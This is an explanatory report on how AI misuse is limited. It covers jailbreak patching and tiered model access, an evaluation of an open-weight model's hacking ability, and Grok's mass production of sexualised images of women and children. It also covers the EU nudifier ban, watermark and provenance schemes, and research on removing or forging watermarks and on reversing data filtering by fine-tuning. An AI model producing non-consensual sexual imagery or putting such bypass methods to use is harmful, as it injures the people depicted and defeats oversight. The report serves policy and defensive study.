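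Such a repair blocks a known technique, but attackers can look for another. OpenAI therefore retests each new model against the jailbreaks found in earlier rounds and keeps a response team on call around the clock. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed rating jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how widely they work and how easy they are to use, to help companies decide which to address first (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

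Operators can also keep records of what people ask. Anthropic requires Fable's users to let it keep their data for 30 days. Users lose some privacy, but the company can look for abuse that isn't visible in any single exchange. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers high-risk and monitors those users across conversations.

Finally, an operator can give different customers different safeguards. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. This lets a hospital's security team use skills that Anthropic withholds from the public. But Anthropic has to check applicants carefully, because an attacker who gets Mythos no longer needs a jailbreak.

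### What is lost once the weights are public

A developer has none of these powers over a copy running on someone else's computer. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. A developer who wants to limit what an open-weight model can do has to act before release, for example by filtering its training data.

Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, had little output control even before Moonshot published its weights. In July 2026, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reported that the model's safeguards hadn't stopped it from trying to develop exploits or carry out attacks. Moonshot later released the weights (TechInformed, *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*), so adding a strong classifier to its own service now wouldn't affect copies people have already downloaded.

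The evaluation also measured how much harm the model could do. On 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Chrome, K3 scored 32%, while the leading US models averaged 76%. K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious result, which the US models achieved on 20 of the 41 flaws. It completed the 32-step attack on a simulated company in one of ten attempts. The testers had given it initial access to the network, which had no active defenders, so this result shows a threat to small and badly protected organisations more than to large ones.

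The testers had switched off the US models' safeguards, so these scores compare what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer would get. With its classifiers on, Fable 5 performs about as well on cyber tasks as the weaker Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's June system card. An attacker who can't break those classifiers may find a less capable open model that never refuses more useful.

Classifiers on hosted models may even have limited K3's hacking ability. US officials have accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that such answers would have included little advanced hacking, because Anthropic's classifiers block it. This would explain why K3 did better on general tests than on exploits, but neither the accusation nor the explanation is proven.

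UK AISI argues that safeguards on the leading models are worth having even if open models eventually catch up, because they give defenders time to fix software and prepare. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the institute warned in July 2026 that this time was short. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, in June. By November, anyone could download K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Mythos 5 in the institute's tests, so defenders had about five months before that level of skill was openly available.

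## What limits sexual deepfakes in practice?

Sexual deepfakes are hardest to make when the company running the image model chooses to block them. The social network X partly blocked them in January 2026, after its chatbot Grok had posted millions of sexualised images in under two weeks. Dedicated "nudification" sites have no reason to block the images they sell, and the EU law against them took effect only on 2 December 2026. People can do very little to prevent deepfakes of themselves from being made.

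### Why people can't withhold their photos

A nudification service needs only one ordinary portrait. Koever (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, describes how users sign up with an email address, get the first few images free and don't need the consent of the person shown. Keeping most photos private gives some protection against attackers who train their own model on a victim, because they need about 20 pictures, but almost none against these services.

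Cloaking doesn't solve the problem of sexual deepfakes, because a person can't cloak pictures that are already online or that friends, schools and employers post. If 300 pictures of someone are online and 95% are cloaked, an attacker can still use the other 15. The cloak would also have to work on whatever model the deepfake service runs, and older cloaks such as PhotoGuard rarely work on newer models.

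Politicians can't keep their pictures private. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography, leaked pictures or candid photos of women. They found 22 members on "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudification app next to the politician's biography, social media accounts or official portrait.

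The same audit concluded that one in six women in the parliament, 46 in all, were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. The researchers also found four men, but only eight members, all women, had manipulated images of themselves online at the time. The others appeared on gateway pages, in forum requests or in leftover search results, some of which may never have led to an image. The larger count measures how many politicians people have targeted. Eight is a minimum for the number depicted, because the researchers searched only known sites and only for names.

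### How many images Grok made

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which owned X at the time. Users can ask Grok's account on X to alter a picture, and it posts the result publicly. On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature for editing real photos, according to an Independent report republished by Newswav. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and users sent Grok a large number of requests to undress women and children in photos.

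Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days.

Two groups independently estimated how many of the images were sexualised:

- The New York Times, where Conger and colleagues work, ran 525,000 of the images through one AI model that looked for women and another that looked for sexual content. Reporters then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, showed sexualised images of women.
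- The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a research and campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. Its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the calculation, which scales this up to about 3 million out of 4.6 million images.

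The two results are closer than they look, because the CCDH also counted men and children. Newswav reports that the CCDH's estimate for women alone was almost 2 million. The CCDH also used a broad definition that included people in underwear or swimwear. Neither count establishes how many of the images showed real people who hadn't agreed, though both groups describe many such images.

The estimate for children is less precise. The CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000 over 11 days. With so few cases in the sample, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

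For comparison, Conger and colleagues cite research on MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Videos take more work than single images, so the totals aren't equivalent, but the forum took years to collect its videos. Using Grok required no technical skill, and it already had an audience.

### What changed after each restriction

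X restricted Grok in two steps. The table combines the dates from Conger and colleagues and Newswav with what observers found afterward.

| Date | What X changed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January 2026 | Only users who paid for certain premium features could create images | The number of images fell significantly |
| 14 January | Grok's X account would no longer produce "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis" | Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits |
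| No change in January | Grok's separate app and website | Users could still make sexual content in private |

The first step shut out most users, including those who wanted harmless edits, but it didn't filter content, so paying customers could continue. The second step targeted content, but its wording named a type of clothing, so users could get something similar by asking for a different garment.

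The episode has an unusual advantage as a test of output control because the photos on X and the people who wanted to misuse them were the same before and after. The change in what Grok's account would post is therefore the most likely reason for the change in what appeared. There is no comparable result for cloaks. But part of the surge would probably have faded anyway once the novelty wore off. Both counts also end on 8 January, so they measure the surge much better than what remained afterward. Some users may have moved to the app, where outsiders couldn't count the images.

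Restricting new images also didn't remove the old ones. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January, at least a week after Grok had posted them. Even when X removed a post, anyone with the direct link could still open the image. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit material still on Grok's platform. This is better evidence of poor clean-up than of a failed filter, because a platform can host old images without generating new ones.

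Governments moved quickly at first. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had all begun investigations by the time the counts came out. Malaysia also banned Grok. Some countries lifted their bans after new safety measures, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of incidents. The threat of losing a national market may have had more effect than any fine, but public anger came at the same time as the bans, and no evidence separates their effects.

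The British investigation has been much slower. It began in January and could lead to a fine of £18 million or 10% of X's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The regulator, Ofcom (2026), was still publishing updates on it in October.

### Sites that sell the images

X had advertisers, app stores and governments to worry about. A nudification site's whole business is the thing that regulators want it to stop.

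*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites were still reachable from Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. The sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, about a sixth of them from the EU. Their main safeguard was a checkbox or pop-up asking users to confirm that they had consent, which records only the user's claim.

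The test also covered ten sites, using a realistic AI-generated picture to avoid using a real person's photo. No site rejected the picture because of its content, eight began processing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. This doesn't quite prove that the sites break the law, because the ban protects identifiable people and the person in the picture didn't exist. A site could in theory block photos of real victims and let this picture through. That seems very unlikely, but the only way to check is with photos of real people. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators either inspect how the sites process uploads or set up a legal way to test them with photos that volunteers donate.

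These nudification sites depend on larger companies. Mantzarlis found that they still used services from Cloudflare and Google, and that Meta was carrying advertisements for the platform behind one of them. Green members of the European Parliament have also criticised the payment companies Visa and Mastercard (party press release, Grüne 2026). In principle, these firms could badly damage the sites' business, since a site that can't take payments or appear in search results loses most of its customers.

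There is little evidence about what happens when such companies act. MrDeepfakes closed in 2025, which took a huge collection of deepfakes offline. However, Shultz and colleagues found that search results for 26 members of parliament still included links to domains that had been taken down, for example after a seizure. They want search engines to drop every result for a seized domain automatically. They also propose that app stores, payment providers, hosts and domain registrars be legally required to check whom they serve, because victims now have to persuade each one separately.

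### What the EU ban requires

The Grok scandal drew more public attention to sexual deepfakes than any of the smaller sites had, Koever writes, and EU lawmakers agreed on a ban in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The ban, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), covers marketing, putting into service or using an AI system that produces realistic material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. A second clause covers child sexual abuse material. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

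The regulation's recitals, which explain how to interpret its articles, set different duties for different people.

| Who | What the ban means for them |
|---|---|
| Makers of apps designed for such images | They need a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted |
| Makers of general image generators and chatbots | If people can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images, they need reasonable and adequate safeguards, and must respond to reported misuse |
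| Developers who release a model openly | They have the same duties, but what counts as a reasonable correction depends on how they released the model |
| Businesses and other professional users | They may not use any AI system for the purpose of making such images; accidental results don't count |

The regulation allows different kinds of safeguards. Its examples include cleaning the training data, refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, and systems for detecting abuse, so both input denial and output control can qualify. The measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently less likely. This standard is sensible because it is based on what the system does, but it is demanding for regulators, who have to test systems to apply it. For example, OpenAI and Google already block prompts that ask for nude pictures of a person, but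 Koever notes that users can get around those blocks.

Much of what Grok produced may fall outside the ban. The recitals exclude partly nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts or show sexually explicit activity, and this exclusion would apply to many pictures of people in swimwear. For such pictures, the rule X adopted for Grok's account in January was stricter than the EU's. The EU's narrower scope protects artistic work, medical uses and clothing try-on apps, but victims of the milder images have to depend on each platform's own rules.

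National authorities enforce most of the ban. Germany has given the job to its network regulator, which received more than 40 new posts for its AI duties, Koever reports. Austria hadn't named an authority by the first day, according to Grüne. The European Commission can act itself when an AI system is part of a very large platform, as Grok is on X, so it could respond to a repeat of the January episode without waiting for a small national office.

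### Takedown rules

Takedown laws apply to images that already exist. According to Shultz and colleagues, new rules in the United States and Britain require sexual deepfakes to be removed within 48 hours, while the EU's rules set no fixed deadline. In September 2026, Ofcom warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading.

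A 48-hour limit would be a real improvement for someone whose classmates are passing around a picture, but it works poorly against mass production. At its average rate in early January, Grok would have posted nearly a million images in 48 hours, including about 400,000 sexualised images of women by the Times's estimate. The victim also has to find the picture before reporting it, and other people can copy it in the meantime. Shultz and colleagues add that the EU's strictest duties apply only to the largest platforms, while most of the material is on small sites, often based outside the EU.

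### What the ban has achieved so far

The ban has been in force for only a few days, so its effects are barely visible. Only one of the ten largest sites appeared to be offline, and it was governed by Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). This is roughly what one would expect if the ban first affects operators within its reach, but one site doesn't establish a pattern, and it may have gone offline for another reason.

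The Commission has sent formal requests for information to Apple, Google and Meta about how they prevent the spread of these tools. That may matter more than pursuing the sites one by one, because the three companies have offices in the EU and substantial revenue to lose. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is also consulting until 8 January 2027 on guidelines for applying the ban. A fair test would repeat the October visit counts in the spring to check whether traffic had fallen overall or only moved to new addresses.

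Open-weight models are the hardest case. At least two of the sites Mantzarlis examined sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba can't switch off copies that other people run, and filtering the training data of new models doesn't affect the older ones people already have.

Lawmakers had to decide how much to blame the original developer for misuse. AlgorithmWatch, a civil-society group, argued that making developers liable for every possible misuse would paralyse open research and leave the market to a few large corporations. The EU mostly accepted this argument. Developers must anticipate ways around their safeguards that need no "significant technical modification". That should include rewording a prompt but probably not fine-tuning. Koever explains that someone who deliberately removes the safeguards from an open model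 becomes responsible for the altered version.

Regulators can pursue a company that sells access to an altered model, but they can do little about a person who runs one at home to make pictures of an acquaintance. The AI Act's rules for users don't cover purely personal, non-professional activity, so the victim would have to use other laws, such as national criminal law. No company sees the request, and the authorities may learn of it only if the pictures get out.

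## Do watermarks and provenance labels limit harm?

Watermarks and provenance labels can expose an AI-made picture that someone passes off as real, as long as the company behind the image generator adds them and nobody removes them. Labels also help only if platforms show them to viewers, and in a March 2026 audit even the best platforms missed a third of the AI content. Labels do little to limit harms that don't depend on deceiving anyone.

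### Signed records and hidden signals

The main standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose steering committee includes Meta and OpenAI. A C2PA record, also known as Content Credentials, is metadata, which means information stored in the file alongside the picture. ImgKey's *C2PA manifest structure*, an unofficial guide, explains how the parts fit together:

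1. The image generator writes a list of statements, for example that an AI model made the picture.
2. It computes a hash of each statement and of the picture. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data.
3. It signs the hashes with a secret key and attaches a certificate that identifies the signer. C2PA (2025) uses the same type of certificate as secure websites.

Anyone can recompute the hashes and check the signature. If someone has edited the picture or the statements, the hashes no longer match. But the signature doesn't prevent the whole record from being deleted, which often happens by accident. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists causes including uploading the file, changing its format, resizing it and taking a screenshot, which creates a new file without the record.

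An invisible watermark is part of the pixels, so it can survive a screenshot. The most widely used is Google's SynthID. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes one neural network that makes slight changes to a finished picture and another that learns to recognise them even after cropping or compression. Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way by October 2025, and OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images in May 2026.

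A watermark holds much less information than a signed record. The version of SynthID for outside companies fits 136 bits into a picture, enough to identify a generator or a customer but not to describe the picture's editing history. OpenAI uses both because the record holds more information and the watermark may remain if the record is lost.

Text is harder to mark because the signal has to be in the choice of words. Google DeepMind (2024) reports that SynthID's text watermark survives mild paraphrasing but becomes much weaker after a thorough rewrite or a translation. It also works less well on factual answers, such as the capital of France, because the model has few wordings to choose from.

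### How a detector decides

StegaStamp, a watermark that academic researchers often test, hides a pattern of 100 bits. The detector reads 100 bits from a picture and counts how many match the pattern. In an unmarked picture, each bit has about an even chance of matching, so

P(at least k matches) = [C(100, k) + C(100, k+1) + … + C(100, 100)] ÷ 2¹⁰⁰

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of 100. The table shows how often a detector would wrongly flag an unmarked picture at different thresholds.

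| Matches required | False-positive rate | False alarms per million unmarked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.8% | about 28,000 |
| 63 | 0.6% | about 6,000 |
| 70 | 0.004% | about 39 |
| 75 | 0.00003% | fewer than 1 |

A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but makes the watermark easier to defeat. If damage to a marked picture leaves 66 matching bits, a detector that requires 63 still flags the picture, but one that requires 70 doesn't.

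Real detectors don't behave exactly like coin flips, so Gowal and colleagues prefer to compare each picture with a collection of pictures known to be unmarked:

p = (1 + number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of unmarked pictures)

Suppose the collection has 9,999 pictures and four of them score at least as high as the new one. Then p = 5 ÷ 10,000 = 0.05%, and a detector with a false-positive limit of 0.1% would flag the new picture. The operator can run a similar test against marked pictures and have the detector give no answer in unclear cases.

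### Everyday edits and deliberate removal

SynthID withstands ordinary editing very well, at least in Google's own tests. Gowal and colleagues applied 30 common changes, such as crops, filters and compression, to 10,000 marked photos. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector caught 99.98% of the edited photos, compared with 90.6% for the best rival. In the hardest test, which combined several changes at their most severe settings, SynthID caught 98% of the photos and no rival caught more than 56%.

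*UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2024) presented a tool for deliberately removing watermarks without knowing how they work or having access to the detector. Kassis and Hengartner reasoned that a watermark able to survive cropping and compression can't depend on particular pixels, so it has to change how strongly the picture varies at different scales, from broad shading to fine texture. Their tool disturbs those variations while trying to keep the picture looking the same.

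The attack was tested on seven watermarks, with 100 pictures for each. The table compares it with an older attack that has a diffusion model redraw the picture. Both attacks also trimmed the edges of the pictures. Without any attack, the detectors found the watermark in every picture.

| Watermark | Main location of the signal | Detected after redrawing | Detected after UnMarker |
|---|---|---|---|
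| Yu1 | Fine texture | 8% | 31% |
| Yu2 | Particular areas of the picture | 3% | 0% |
| HiDDeN | Fine texture | 0% | 0% |
| PTW | Fine texture | 16% | 11% |
| StableSignature | Fine texture | 0% | 4% |
| StegaStamp | Broad structure | 95% | 43% |
| Tree-Ring | Broad structure | 79% | 40% |

UnMarker's main advance was against StegaStamp and Tree-Ring, the watermarks researchers had considered most robust. The older method mostly failed against both, even though it altered the pictures three to four times as much by the LPIPS measure.

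Kassis and Hengartner are too harsh in calling a watermark useless once its detector catches fewer than half of the marked pictures. They reason that guessing would do as well, but a coin flip would also flag half of the real pictures. If UnMarker processed 100 watermarked fakes and they were mixed with 100 real pictures, StegaStamp's detector would flag 43 of the fakes and at most one real picture, so about 98% of its alarms would be correct. Of the 156 pictures it didn't flag, 57 would be fake. After an attack like this, finding a watermark is still good evidence that a picture is AI-made, but finding none is weak evidence that it's real.

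SynthID wasn't among the seven. United Nations University's article *UnMarker* reports that the tool cut SynthID's detection rate from 100% to about 21%, but this figure is second-hand and lacks the detail of the main experiment. AI Directory's *Developer claims Google SynthID watermark can be copied or weakened* reports that a developer published code in April 2026 for weakening SynthID or adding it to other pictures, though Google disputes that the code can remove it reliably. SynthID is probably harder to remove than the academic watermarks, but there is too little independent evidence to say how much harder.

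Removing watermarks became easier in 2026. Pleimling and colleagues found that general image editors can now strip some of them. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) reports that adding a new watermark can erase the old one, because embedding a mark and removing one are nearly the same mathematical problem. Whoever marks the picture last can then plausibly claim to have made it. Defenders are also adapting. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026) proposes a design meant specifically to resist UnMarker.

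### Is a permanent watermark possible?

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved that no watermark can withstand every attacker, given two assumptions. They call a watermark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without making the output noticeably worse. Their theorem rules out strong watermarks when the attacker has

- a way to judge whether an output is still a good response to the prompt, and
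- a way to make small random changes that often preserve quality and that, over many steps, can lead to a wide range of other good outputs.

The attacker keeps changing the response and rejects any change that lowers its quality. Eventually the result is close to a random choice from all good responses. Only a small share of these can carry the watermark, because otherwise the detector would raise too many false alarms. If the share is 1%, a random good response has a 99% chance of being unmarked. Keeping the detector secret doesn't help, because the attacker never uses it.

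This works because the attacker doesn't need to preserve the original output. For example, a student who wants to hide that a chatbot wrote an essay can change the points it makes, as long as the new version would get the same grade.

The researchers tried the attack on three text watermarks and measured each one's strength by its z-score, the number of standard deviations a text scores above the level expected of unmarked text. The attack lowered the average z-scores from 3.5–8.2 to 0.7–1.6. All three ended below 1.645, a lenient threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unmarked texts. GPT-4 judged the attacked texts slightly worse than the originals, with average scores of −0.07 to −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1.

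Both assumptions seem reasonable, and the first gets easier to meet as models improve at judging text and pictures. But the theorem doesn't show how much it would cost to attack a particular product. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and aim to make attacks too expensive to carry out on a large scale. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues themselves note that weaker watermarks can still make misinformation less convenient to produce and help developers keep AI-made material out of training data.

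### What watermarks can do that cloaks can't

Watermarks and cloaks are both faint patterns in files that other people can copy and alter. But a cloak has to disrupt models its maker has never seen, while a watermark only has to work with its own detector. A company can keep that detector private so that attackers can't check whether they have removed the watermark.

The company can also improve the detector later. Gowal and colleagues point out that they can't change the marks on pictures already in circulation but can update the decoder at any time. A better decoder may therefore recognise a damaged mark in a picture from years ago, if some of the signal remains. An artist who gets a better cloak can't use it to protect old copies.

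Detectors are becoming harder to keep private, however. Google has made SynthID checks available to everyone through Gemini, Chrome and Search, according to EBU Spotlight, and California now requires large AI services to provide a free detection tool. These tools help readers but also let attackers test their work. Operators can slow attackers down by limiting how many checks each person makes, which wouldn't affect someone who wants to check one suspicious photo.

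### Forged watermarks on real photographs

An attacker may want to add a watermark instead of removing one. A politician caught on camera could have an AI watermark added to the photo and then dismiss it as fake. Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage that liars get from the existence of convincing fakes. A forged watermark could also make a company appear to have generated abusive material, or lead to false accusations against one of its users.

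Elsahar, Lacatusu and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, forged several watermarks that are added to finished images. Each forgery required only one watermarked image and no knowledge of the watermarking method. Watermarks built into the generation process are also vulnerable. *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026) describes attacks that use a substitute model to copy a company's watermark onto an image the company never made.

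Forgery is arguably worse than removal because it makes positive results unreliable, and those are the only results people could otherwise trust. *Reject and Report* (2026) proposes a watermark that reveals when someone has forged it, and demonstrates it on forgeries that include a real photograph from a US military archive. SynthID's developers tried to prevent copying by making each mark depend on the picture's content. They also suggest that companies keep a compact record of every picture they generate, and require a picture to match a record as well as carry the watermark. A real photograph with a forged mark would then fail the check, but storage costs and false matches would grow with the number of records.

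C2PA records are harder to forge, since an attacker would need the company's secret key to sign one in its name.

### What happens on real platforms

A watermark helped expose a hoax picture of US senator Mitch McConnell in July 2026. McConnell had been in hospital and largely out of public view, and the picture fed speculation about his health. The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the picture's SynthID mark was still detectable after screenshots and sharing across several platforms, and showed that the picture was AI-made. Whoever made it had used a tool that adds SynthID and hadn't removed the mark, so the case doesn't show how well SynthID would work against a careful forger.

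Checking tools have also given confusing answers. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) asked Google's chatbot Gemini three times about a doctored photo of a woman crying that the White House had posted on X. Gemini first found signs of Google's AI tools, then called the picture authentic, and finally answered that Google's AI hadn't made it. In July, Lead Stories' *Google Gemini SynthID Detector Confuses Results Within Same Chat* (2026) described a fault that mixed up results for different pictures, and Google then fixed it. Problems like these may come from the chatbot reporting the result rather than the watermark, but a reader can't tell which. OpenAI's checker handles uncertainty better because it gives no verdict when it finds neither a watermark nor a C2PA record.

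Most people will never check a picture themselves, so they depend on platforms to display labels. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested whether platforms do so in October 2025 by publishing 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

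A second audit in March 2026, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, used more than 200 new images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images (14%) and was the only one of the five platforms that hadn't improved.

Some of the failures came from companies using different metadata. Meta's generator put its notice in an older metadata field that Instagram recognised in some pictures but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*. This mismatch is fairly easy to fix. But Indicator used mainstream tools and wasn't trying to evade detection, so labelling would almost certainly fail more often for someone who was.

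These audits count labels but don't measure whether labels change what viewers believe or share. A label also describes how a picture was made, not whether its message is true. An AI-made illustration of a real flood and an AI-made picture of an invented one could get the same label. And if viewers get used to seeing labels, they may trust unlabelled fakes more.

### What the law now requires

Marking AI content was mostly voluntary until August 2026, when duties began in both the EU and California. The table lists their main dates.

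| Date | Place | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU | Companies must put machine-readable marks on text, images, video and audio from new generative AI systems |
| 2 August 2026 | California | AI services with more than a million monthly users must put hidden marks in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label and provide a free detection tool |
| 2 December 2026 | EU | The marking duty extends to systems that were on the market before 2 August |
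| 1 January 2027 | California | Large platforms must check the content they distribute for standard provenance data |
| 1 January 2028 | California | Makers of new cameras and other recording devices must let users add a hidden mark to what they record |

The EU's rules are in Article 50 of the AI Act, which also requires chatbots to identify themselves as AI unless this is obvious. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that in July lawmakers postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but did not change the substance of the Article 50 duties. According to ComplianceHub, the extra time for older systems covered only the marking duty. Breaking the rules can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation. Companies don't have to label content they published before the rules applied.

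Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) sets out the California duties that began in August, and BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853* covers those that begin in 2027 and 2028. The 2027 duty may matter most, because it applies to the platforms where Indicator found labels going missing. The 2028 duty helps photographers prove that a picture came from a camera. Such proof could become more useful than marking fakes, since honest photographers have a reason to keep the mark.

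Both laws depend on companies complying. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can leave out the step that adds a watermark.

### Which harms depend on deception

A label can reduce harm caused by false beliefs about where something came from, as with fake photos of politicians, invented evidence and cloned voices in fraudulent phone calls. But the warning has to reach people before they act, and someone on the phone with a fraudster is unlikely to stop and run the audio through a detector.

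Sexual deepfakes usually hurt the victim whether or not viewers know they're fake. In January 2026, Grok's own account posted its sexualised pictures on X, so viewers could see where they came from, but this didn't protect the people in them. A watermark could still help investigators identify the service that made a picture, which regulators have reason to do because of the ban on nudification apps.

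Labels also do little to limit harm from style mimicry. A customer who wants a cheap imitation of an illustrator's work generally knows that a machine made it, and a label won't change the price. A label helps only if someone sells the imitation as the illustrator's own work, or if the customer wants human-made art.

Weapons advice is the clearest case in which labels don't limit harm. Someone who asks a chatbot how to make a poison already knows the answer comes from an AI, and the instructions work equally well with a watermark.

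## What carries over from image protection to weapons and cyberattack risks?

The failure of image cloaks is a good reason to distrust any defence that its maker can't change after release, including the safeguards in an open-weight model. But it gives little reason to expect training-data filtering to fail. A cloak is meant to hide something that is still in the picture from a model that someone else controls, whereas a developer who filters removes the text from their own model's training data. Filtering has a different weakness, which is that an attacker who has the missing data can put much of it back with little effort.

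The table compares both with classifiers on a hosted model.

| | Cloaked image | Filtered open-weight model | Hosted model with classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can act last? | The attacker | The attacker | The operator, until someone finds a new jailbreak |
| Is the information still there? | Yes, under the cloak | Mostly not | Yes, in the model |
| Who controls training? | The mimic or an AI company | The developer, then anyone who fine-tunes the release | The developer |
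| What does an attacker need? | About 18 pictures and ordinary software | Up to about 300 million tokens of specialist text, or the right facts in a prompt | A working jailbreak |
| Is the material available elsewhere? | Often, as uncloaked copies | It depends on the subject | Perhaps, from a less protected model |
| How bad is one failure? | Usually harm to one person | Possibly mass harm | Possibly mass harm |

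### Who acts last

Like an artist who posts a cloaked picture, a developer who releases a model's weights can't change the copies that other people save. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that access controls fail once capable models are widely available, because nobody can effectively update the safeguards on an open-weight model. Access controls on closed models can fail too, since the weights can leak and competitors can build similar models.

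The operator of a hosted model can retrain a classifier within days after an attacker gets past it, but can't take back answers the model has already given. How much this matters depends on the harm. If an attacker extracts code that exploits a flaw in a web browser, the browser's maker can fix the flaw and the code stops working on updated computers, whereas no update can make a working weapons procedure fail.

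Filters are much slower to repair than classifiers, even before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work on training data as a powerful way to control what models can do, but expensive, error-prone and slow to give researchers results. A developer who finds a gap in the filter after months of training may be tempted to release the model anyway.

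### Hidden knowledge and missing knowledge

A cloaked painting has to look right to people, so the artist's style is still visible. A model that learned to process pictures much as people do would detect the style too. Better cloaking software can't solve this problem without making the change to the painting visible.

Refusal training and unlearning resemble cloaks more than data filtering does, because they hide knowledge that the language model still has. A model trained on well-filtered data has much less hidden knowledge to uncover. The experience with cloaks should therefore reduce confidence in refusal training and unlearning the most.

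Developers also have an advantage over artists because they control training, but this doesn't guarantee that a model will lack the ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still good at exploiting software after Moonshot removed security material from its later training.

### What it costs to put the data back

A mimic can save 18 pictures by hand in a few minutes, but EleutherAI's longest attack on its filtered models used about 300 million tokens. That is as much text as 30,000 scientific papers, if a paper averages 10,000 tokens, and the attacker needs papers on the right subject.

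The computing power is cheap in both cases. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a study by UK AISI, Oxford and others, estimates that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50. The researchers describe this as reversing the filter, which is a slight overstatement because EleutherAI's models still scored below the unfiltered one after fine-tuning. They also note that the estimate assumes the attacker already has a suitable dataset and knows how to fine-tune a model.

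Their own experiments provide the comparison that was missing for Evo 2. They trained pairs of protein models that differed only in whether the training data included viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and tested how well each model predicted the effects of mutations. From the smallest size to the largest, the correlation between predictions and laboratory results on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and 0.071 for the filtered ones. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 for both, so the filter weakened the models mainly on viruses.

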